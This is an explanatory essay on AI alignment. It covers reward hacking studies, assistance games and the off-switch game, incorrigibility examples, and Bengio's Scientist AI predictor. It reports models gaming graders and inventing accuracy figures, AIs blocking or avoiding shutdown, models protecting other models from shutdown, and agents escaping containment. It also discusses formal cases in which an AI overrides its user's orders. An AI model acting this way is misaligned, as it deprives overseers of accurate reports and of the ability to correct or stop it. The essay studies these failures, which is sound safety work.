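In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied Goodhart's law in language models. They used one reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges, and optimised against a second, the proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the first model's score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the "ground truth" here was itself a fixed model, which limits what the study shows about human judgements.

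*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) mentions a 2025 experiment that found related failures with best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and picks the one with the highest score. This method needs no further training or ability to act, so a tool that only displays its top-ranked option can have the same problem.

Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute it partly to the information lost when developers reduce many goals to a single score, which lets very different behaviour earn the same reward. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem can give a fabricated argument the same score as a valid proof.

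Programming tasks offer many opportunities for this because they use tests as a proxy for correctness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines tasks that ask an agent to fix a known bug in an older version of a software project. Researchers usually build these tasks by copying the project's whole repository and resetting it to the earlier version. An agent may then search its environment for the original fix instead of working one out.

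*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. It finished in two steps by finding a file meant for the grading program and copying the answers. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model. It read the code that would check its work, found that the code never opened the model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented accuracy figures.

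The share of runs with such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning. This suggests that optimising for rewards makes exploits more likely, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Each model was tested on only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, and the models are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

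The evidence on whether models cheat more on harder tasks is mixed. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same tendency in text-based games for most of the five models tested. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, models cheated less on a harder set of programming problems, perhaps because cheating was also harder there.

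*Countdown-Code* also tracked models during training. Cheating began when the true reward stopped improving or started to fall, so some models apparently began exploiting the flaw once they stopped getting better at the task itself. This pattern resembles the curves in the 2023 study, but here the true reward didn't depend on another model's scores.

This evidence shows that trained systems find and use flaws in their objectives, as the theorems assume. It does not show that reward hacking increases with capability in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining rates from different experiments, because opportunities to cheat and methods of counting exploits differ between them.

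### Failures that people can fix

The cheating in these experiments did little damage, and researchers could often prevent it. When Thaman made simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grading files, exploits fell by 87.7% and the models solved just as many tasks. With the answer file gone, o3 searched the log as intended. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. After the first complaint about D, for example, the travel assistant's programmer could require at least an hour between flights.

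This reply is strong because it rejects assumptions that the theorems need. The programmer changes the objective, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem and Marklund and colleagues' theorems assume a fixed one. The new rule also excludes thousands of impossible itineraries that the programmer has never seen, which couldn't happen if the values of different outcomes were independent. And real systems search much less thoroughly than the ideal maximisers in the proofs. The reply suggests that people often don't need to write a correct objective on the first attempt, though it doesn't show that anyone can.

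Marklund and colleagues respond that designers can exclude any particular failure once they know about it, but can't list all possible failures in advance. If the formula requires at least an hour between flights, the assistant might next choose an itinerary that lands at one London airport and leaves from another 65 minutes later. The traveller can recover from several such mistakes while the programmer improves the formula.

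In their power grid example, a utility company rewards an agent for reducing outages and passing regular safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The agent therefore raises the shutdown limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall and the agent passes its safety tests, so the company sees no reason to change the objective until a much larger blackout occurs.

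How well people can fix a bad objective therefore depends on whether they notice the problem in time and can undo the damage. With a tool, the traveller can catch D's fifteen-minute connection before paying for the ticket, if the display shows it.

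## The case for an AI that aims at its users' values while unsure what they are

When the travel assistant's programmer adds a rule after each complaint, the programmer learns what travellers want and the program follows the latest rules. Some researchers propose that the program do the learning instead. They would give it the indirect objective of serving the traveller's values and leave it unsure at first what those values are. Then nobody has to write down everything people care about. The system may also have a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence about its own goal.

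### A pool of possible utility functions

Daniel Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011) describes an early design of this kind. According to the forum's wiki page *Value learning*, Dewey rejected plain reinforcement learning because an agent can maximise its rewards in ways that serve nobody's values. Dewey's agent instead assigns a probability to each utility function in a pool of possible ones, based on everything it has observed so far.

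Dewey's *Value loading* defines the terms of the rule. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_w p(w | e, a) × Σ_u p(C(u) | w) × u(w).

Here e is the evidence so far, w is a way the world might be, u is a candidate utility function, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct one. The agent averages over both what might happen and what might be good. If it completely trusts its programmers and they have said that cake is better than death, it assigns more probability to utility functions that rank cake above death.

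Suppose the travel assistant thinks that the traveller values an hour at either 15 or 20 euros, with even odds.

| Flight | Utility at 15 euros an hour | Utility at 20 euros an hour | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −350 | −400 | −375 |
| B | −360 | −380 | −370 |
| C | −360 | −430 | −395 |

If the assistant has to choose now, it buys B. If it can ask first, it will buy A or B depending on the answer, for an average of (−350 − 380)/2 = −365. That is 5 points better than buying B now, so the assistant should ask if the bother to the traveller is worth less than 5 points. With a direct objective, it would have no reason to ask what an hour is worth.

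The designer still has to choose the relative scale of the candidate utility functions in advance. If the programmer wrote the 15-euro function in cents, its preference for A would count a hundred times as much, and A would win. The designer also has to choose in advance the rule for p(C(u) | w), which determines what counts as evidence that a utility function is correct. Most objections to value learning concern what happens if this rule is wrong.

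### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has based a general proposal for AI on this approach. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019): a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should be uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. An earlier version in *Scientific American* used the term "human values" instead of "preferences" and added that the machine has no purpose of its own. Russell expects the usual approach, in which designers supply the objective, to become untenable in real-world applications because nobody can specify objectives completely and correctly.

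Researchers make these principles precise with a model called an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one utility function that only the human knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to two papers from 2014 and 2016. The game begins by drawing a hidden parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. At each step, the human and the assistant both act, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H is the human's action and a_R is the assistant's. The assistant tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted.

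Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, so a chatbot can gain reward by fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ and not on the ratings, so a traveller's mistaken approval of a bad flight doesn't increase the assistant's reward. The assistant might still gain reward by changing what the traveller wants, but the basic model rules this out by keeping θ constant.

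### Why the assistant leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of model to study shutdown. An AI is considering an action with utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI can take the action at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let the AI act or switch it off.

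A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human's decision, the best the AI can do is act or switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected utility, so the gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose a booking is worth +10 to the traveller with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The assistant's options have these expected utilities:

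- Switch itself off: 0
- Book at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- Propose the booking and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting gains 3 points because the traveller stops exactly the bookings that would do harm. The gain is never negative if the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The maximiser that disabled its switch to avoid a 10% risk of shutdown had no such reason to wait, because shutdown carried no information about its goal. In the off-switch game, the travel assistant also has no reason to wait if shutdown happens at random. If lightning had a 30% chance of turning it off before it could book, waiting through the storm would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 4 it would get by booking at once. Waiting for the traveller is better because the traveller, who also turns it off 30% of the time, does so only when the booking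 is bad.

The model leaves out the effort of answering questions. If that effort outweighs 3 points for the traveller, the assistant should book without asking. An assistant that took this into account would skip small questions, as a good human assistant does, but it would also need a good estimate of what the traveller's time is worth.

### Users who make mistakes

People sometimes approve bad proposals and reject good ones. If the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

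0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. In this example, the assistant should defer only if the traveller is wrong less often than the assistant would be if it always booked. The more confident the assistant is that booking is right, the more reliable the traveller must be for deferring to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the booking is good | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting, if the traveller never errs | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
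|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the assistant gains nothing even from a perfect judge, and any chance of error is a reason to act alone.

Results like these depend on how people err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to irrational humans. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that this analysis unrealistically models such humans as minimising their own utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more random choices. At β = 5, someone misjudges a booking worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, but one worth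 +50 or −50 less than once in 20,000 times. This seems too optimistic for complicated plans, which can be important and hard to judge.

If the AI's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring to such a person is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to wait if it is unsure and the human's decisions track U closely. It has less if it expects the action to do a lot of good or harm, because a mistaken correction then costs more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

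The tolerable error rate can be much lower than the table suggests. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant called Rob deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. The threshold is this low because Rob thinks there is only a 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, and she would then lose just 5 points on average, whereas she would lose an average of 45 by wrongly rejecting a good hotel.

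Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Neth also shows that wanting to learn is different from deferring. At an error rate of 2%, Rob is willing to hear Alice's answer but would book the hotel whatever she said. This matters little for a hotel, but Neth is more worried about an AI that is confident in a plan to stop climate change, when the plan would also permanently turn the sky orange.

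Making the AI less sure of itself would strengthen its incentive to ask, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An AI that is less confident than the evidence warrants makes worse proposals, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Uncertainty is still necessary in many cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* proves that if a human is only roughly rational, an AI will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the human's utility function instead of relying on a single best guess. The paper also points out that some apparent mistakes come from forcing people to choose. A traveller who cannot compare two hotels may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an assistant that mistakes this for irrationality will have less reason to defer. The paper therefore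 recommends letting people leave options unranked.

### Deference that runs out

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to this approach is the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is uncertain about human values has a reason to learn about them, but once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to let people overrule it. The table of error rates shows this effect, with the gain from waiting falling from 3 points to 0.1 as the assistant's confidence rises from 70% to 99%.

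The problem can also begin before the AI has learned anything. Suppose the travel assistant can block its off switch, study the traveller's emails and past trips, and then decide by itself. If it would still misjudge the booking with probability d, this plan is worth 7 − 10d, while letting the traveller decide is worth 7 − 10e. The assistant prefers to block the switch if d is less than e and blocking has little downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information in their model, and that other sources could create this incentive.

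Defenders of value learning can reply that a successful system should behave this way. If the assistant's estimate of the traveller's values is more accurate than the traveller's snap judgements, overruling a mistaken rejection serves the traveller. People might still want the final say, but a system that had learned their values would take that into account.

This reply assumes that the system learns the right values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it may ask people which one they prefer. If they object to the paperclips themselves, it has no reason to listen, because the objection is wrong under every possibility it considers.

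*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a similar failure. An AI can take a cautious action worth 1 point or a bold one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The bold action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the AI calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects at least 2 points from the bold action and takes it whatever the human orders. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the action loses 50 points, which is an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases. The human can't make up for this in the other cases, because they yield at most 2 points each.

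Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI also expects more from continuing than from stopping. If programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the cautious action and turn the AI off if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the AI finds a way to avoid situations where the switch works.

Carey's example shows that the off-switch result depends on the AI already aiming at the human's utility and having an accurate model of how that utility might vary. Neth similarly argues that the right starting probabilities may be as hard to specify as the right reward function. Value learning can correct mistakes within the range of values the designer allowed for, but people want an off switch partly in case the designer got that range wrong. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*,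 instead makes deference a separate objective with priority over the task, so that deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about values.

### Orders the assistant cannot explain

Flight D, with its impossible connection, creates the same kind of problem. D is cheaper and faster than A, so an assistant that is unsure only how much an hour is worth cannot explain why a traveller would order A, whatever value it estimates.

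*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that an AI that acts on its estimate of someone's preferences will follow an order only if some possible estimate would make it optimal. The travel assistant would therefore treat the order for A as a mistake and book D.

Yet Milli and colleagues also show why designers might not want an AI that follows every order. If a human makes mistakes, an AI that infers the human's preferences correctly can do better than one that simply obeys, but only by disobeying some orders. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the AI can eventually gain. For an AI with a perfect model, obeying every order is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational.

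Milli and colleagues tested imperfect models in simulations where an AI chose among ten actions and judged them by ten features. When they left relevant features out of its model, the AI obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that followed every order. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would with the correct model but still did better than the always-obedient AI. This suggests that a programmer should include connection times, departure times, airports and airlines even if most travellers don't care about them.

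They also tested a way to detect missing features. The AI obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether its model would have led it to do the same if that were the only order it had seen. If the model fails this test too often, the AI keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

The test is useful because nobody has to know which feature is missing. A travel assistant could notice that the traveller keeps asking for flights its model can't explain, and stop relying on the model. But it would miss a feature that made no difference to the bookings it had seen. If the first ten trips were all direct flights, the assistant may already be confident in its model when the traveller first changes planes on the eleventh.

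### Information the user doesn't have

An AI may also avoid shutdown when its goal is correct and the human is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this can happen if the AI and the human each have information the other lacks.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files and an assistant has code to do it. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

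| Computer | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should accept, because it is worth +2. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. Old code then gives +3 or −1. With new code, the user refuses on version 1.0, which gives 0, and accepts on 2.0, which gives +5. The average payoff rises to 7/4. The assistant bypasses the user because old code does more good than harm on average, and the user can't tell which kind of code the assistant has.

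If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it has, the user could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if an AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. This supports Karnofsky's emphasis on clear reports. But an AI that searches millions of documents can't pass on everything it has read, and partial measures can make it defer less often. In some games, this happens when the human gets more information, the AI gets less, or the two get a limited way to communicate. Nayebi explains that the AI's decision to wait conveys information to the human, so changing what either side knows can change when waiting is useful.

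The model shows that shared goals and a rational user aren't enough to guarantee that an AI will defer to its user. It covers only one decision, assumes that getting the user's feedback has no downside, and doesn't show how often real assistants would face such a choice.

### One choice, many possible values

All these models assume that the AI can learn what people value from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough. In their model, an observer sees only a person's behaviour, not the reward function that represents what the person values or the planner that turns those values into behaviour.

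Suppose a traveller always picks A. At least three explanations fit:

- The traveller values an hour at 15 euros and chooses the best flight.
- The traveller has exactly the opposite values and always chooses the worst flight.
- The traveller doesn't care which flight it is and picks A out of habit.

They all predict the same choices, so watching more trips won't help. Every reward function fits the behaviour if the observer can pair it with any planner. An AI's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. Whatever the AI does, its regret under at least one of these functions would be at least half the maximum possible.

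Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this ambiguity can't be resolved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to that length. The explanation from habit takes a shorter program than a realistic account of human values and biases, so a preference for simplicity can favour it over the truth.

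An AI therefore needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to values. For example, it might assume that people usually choose what they like but often underestimate how tired they will be after a long flight. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. Designers can try to build these assumptions in, so the theorem doesn't make value learning impossible.

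Designers therefore still have to specify part of the answer. For example, the assistant that mistook an employer's price limit for the traveller's own preference would also have less reason to defer as it grew more confident. Asking the traveller is often better than guessing from bookings, but the assistant still has to assume something about how honest and well informed the replies are.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

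Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small settings, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one based on the video game *Minecraft*. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan, which is one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point whenever either makes a mistake.

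The assistant has to infer the plan from what the human does. It can do some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Various changes raised its share of the finished house from 0% to 7.2%. One of them rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that training with this reward is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

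The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to build. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, the program uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose a promising one, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Working with a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158.

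The simulated human had to behave like real people, which is the practical side of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that assumed people pursue the goal with almost no mistakes were poor at predicting their actions and built much faster than they did. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning worked best overall, and the researchers used it to compare training methods.

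| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also preferred the assistant trained in the game. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. When the assistant made a wall too high and the human removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

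This is good evidence that an AI can learn to help with a goal it can't see, even when there are too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the methods companies use, since Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF. They also didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The training program could score every block exactly because it had the plan, but no such plan exists for what a traveller or a company values.

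Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it wouldn't earn a high score by convincing the simulated user that an unfinished task was done. For programming, hidden tests could serve as the judge, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed. But the judge or the tests would be a proxy for what real users want, and the assistant could learn to exploit flaws in that proxy, as agents already do in programming tasks.

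## The case for a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

An assistant trained against hidden tests can gain from any flaw in them, because its reward depends on the results of its actions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes removing that kind of reward from training. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, is developing a system called Scientist AI, whose core only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Karnofsky's tool relied on such a component, the `prediction_function`, but he never explained how to build one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design and argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version of it.

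### Where unwanted goals come from

Bengio and colleagues trace the main worries about advanced AI to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may not notice. Developers first train a language model to continue human writing, so it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards it for pleasing its raters, so it learns to choose words for their effect on the raters. This leads to flattery and could lead to deception, which is more serious.

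In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that some models have disobeyed instructions to protect other models from shutdown. He attributes this to imitation, because people often protect others like themselves and protecting another model doesn't obviously help with any task. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests the same explanation. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio also points to agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on tasks, and to others that coordinated cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

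These cases show that trained agents can pursue aims their developers didn't intend, but not how much each stage of training contributes. Scientist AI changes both stages, so its safety doesn't depend on which one is responsible. If only the rewards were at fault, though, developers could avoid some of that work by keeping their existing language models and changing just the later training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which introduced the Scientist AI proposal in 2025, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but have no goals and few ways to act.

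### What people wrote and what is true

If a thousand web pages state that passengers can make flight D's fifteen-minute connection, a language model trained to imitate text would learn to state it too. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a particular website made this claim on a particular date. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements enter the data as facts, which are written in a different syntax.

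The predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, favouring short ones, and updating on all the data. For example, say the chance that passengers can make the connection is 5% before anyone reads the web pages. All thousand pages copy one announcement by the airline, which would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The posterior is then

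(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%.

The other 999 pages don't raise this figure, because copying explains them.

A second component, the explainer, suggests unobserved statements that might account for the data, such as "the airline measured the walk between gates". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over them. When the data contain a claim, the explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. This makes the predictor estimate what is true of the connection itself, even if its data contain only what people wrote about it. Users can also read the suggested statements as an explanation.

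### Training without a reward for results

The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior, and it reaches zero only when every answer matches. The dataset stays fixed during training. Developers must not reward a predictor, or choose one version over another, because of what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

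LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the rule with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also wants to predict the result. He can make his prediction correct by predicting a loss and then playing badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier proposals for oracles had the same flaw, because they would have rewarded the oracle for being accurate in the future. Such an oracle might lie today to get more computing power, or try to make the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone. Staying switched on would also help it, as in the shutdown calculation. A predictor trained only to explain existing data gets no reward for doing any of this.

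The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, just as a climate model can forecast the effects of a policy without favouring any policy. Developers may also add those effects to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. But they must not keep whichever version did best after release, which rules out the kind of testing on users that Branwen attributes to Google Maps.

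Accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. A counter moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals whatever probability the system announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in this range is therefore correct. Let b(z) be the announced chance of moving up from position z, minus 1/2. If nothing in the data distinguishes up from down, a predictor with no preference must treat mirror-image positions alike:

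b(−z) = −b(z).

To steer the counter to 3 from every starting value, the predictor would have to push it up from both 1 and −1, which this equation forbids. The predictor could still steer it to 0, so the symmetry rules out many targets but not all. The paper applies the requirement to the training process, not to every predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor can break the symmetry through uneven errors. It concedes that the requirement is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

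### Code that acts and withholds answers

The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the predictor, does everything else, such as running searches or releasing answers. Before releasing an answer, it runs a check called the guardrail, in which the predictor estimates the chance of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If the difference is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

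In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. Bengio and colleagues measure how much releasing an answer increases the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without an answer, releasing it would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.8. A guardrail that limits the increase to, say, 0.1 would block the answer. The same check could apply to a separate agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch, the example in *AI Safety*.

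Someone still has to describe the harms, which is a smaller version of the problem of writing down what people care about. The designers can use plain language, and Bengio expects an ambiguous description to lead to more refusals because the predictor considers every plausible reading. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail. The predictor's training never involves searching for gaps in the definition, unlike the travel assistant's search, which found the gap in the flight formula.

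### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

The safety theorem concerns a particular harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, rather than using a system that never answers, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than the designers' limit. The theorem uses the ideal posterior's estimate of this increase, and that estimate could be wrong.

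The predictor supplies the guardrail's estimates, so it can cause the harm only if it underestimates the danger of its own answers. If the harm takes many steps, it has to do so repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that slowly makes 100 healthy users seriously ill by giving each of them 100 risky replies. The guardrail would have to approve all 10,000. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

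That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. It sorts predictors into bands with a similar training loss, meaning a similar overall distance from the posterior, and states that at every point in training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

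The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small, and nobody can compute either number directly. R could be much larger than the chatbot example suggests if the errors have a common cause. For example, if one predictor in a thousand had learned to underrate the harm done by flattery, each such predictor might make all 10,000 errors, and R would be about one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if dangerous errors barely affect the training loss.

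The argument for a small C is that nothing in training pushes the predictor towards the harm. A random network can't forecast the weather, but it learns to because the objective rewards accurate forecasts. The objective doesn't reward hiding danger, and it penalises the inaccuracy that hiding danger causes. This is a good reason to expect less deception than from a system rewarded for results. It is weaker support for an astronomically small probability, because training could favour dangerous predictors by accident.

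This could happen, for example, if the network develops a planner with its own goal because planning helps it make predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would either show up in the explainer's statements or have to keep distorting the harm estimates. They accept that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

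Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses. Failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim, partly because random networks almost never have losses as low as a well-trained network's, so the most important loss bands are the hardest to sample.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and not an absolute guarantee. It covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other sources of harm:

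- people who deliberately use honest predictions to do damage
- honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, including hazards that the data don't reveal
- training data or starting assumptions that someone has chosen in order to steer the answers
- hostile inputs designed to trick the system
- agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact

The case for this predictor excludes a large risk, misuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to gain lasting political control is probably a more likely catastrophe than AI escaping human control. Tallinn raised the same problem for Karnofsky's tool with his "master" program.

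The theorem also assumes that a guardrail based on the ideal posterior would keep the total risk low. Checking one answer at a time doesn't ensure this. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of a disaster by as much as 0.01, and these increases accumulate, five hundred permitted answers could raise its probability from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole period of use, but leave the details to later work.

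### Predictions that change what they predict

If people trust a system's election forecast, the forecast can decide the election. Suppose candidate A has a 60% chance of winning if the system makes no forecast. If it announces a chance of 50% or more, this encourages A's supporters and raises the chance to 90%. If it announces a lower chance, A's chance drops to 10%.

| Announced chance that A wins | Chance after the announcement | Is the forecast correct? |
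|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 40% | 10% | No |
| 60% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

Two forecasts are correct, and choosing between them largely chooses the winner. Bengio and colleagues handle this by having the predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. The number q that the scaffold releases should satisfy

q = Q(A wins | the system announces q).

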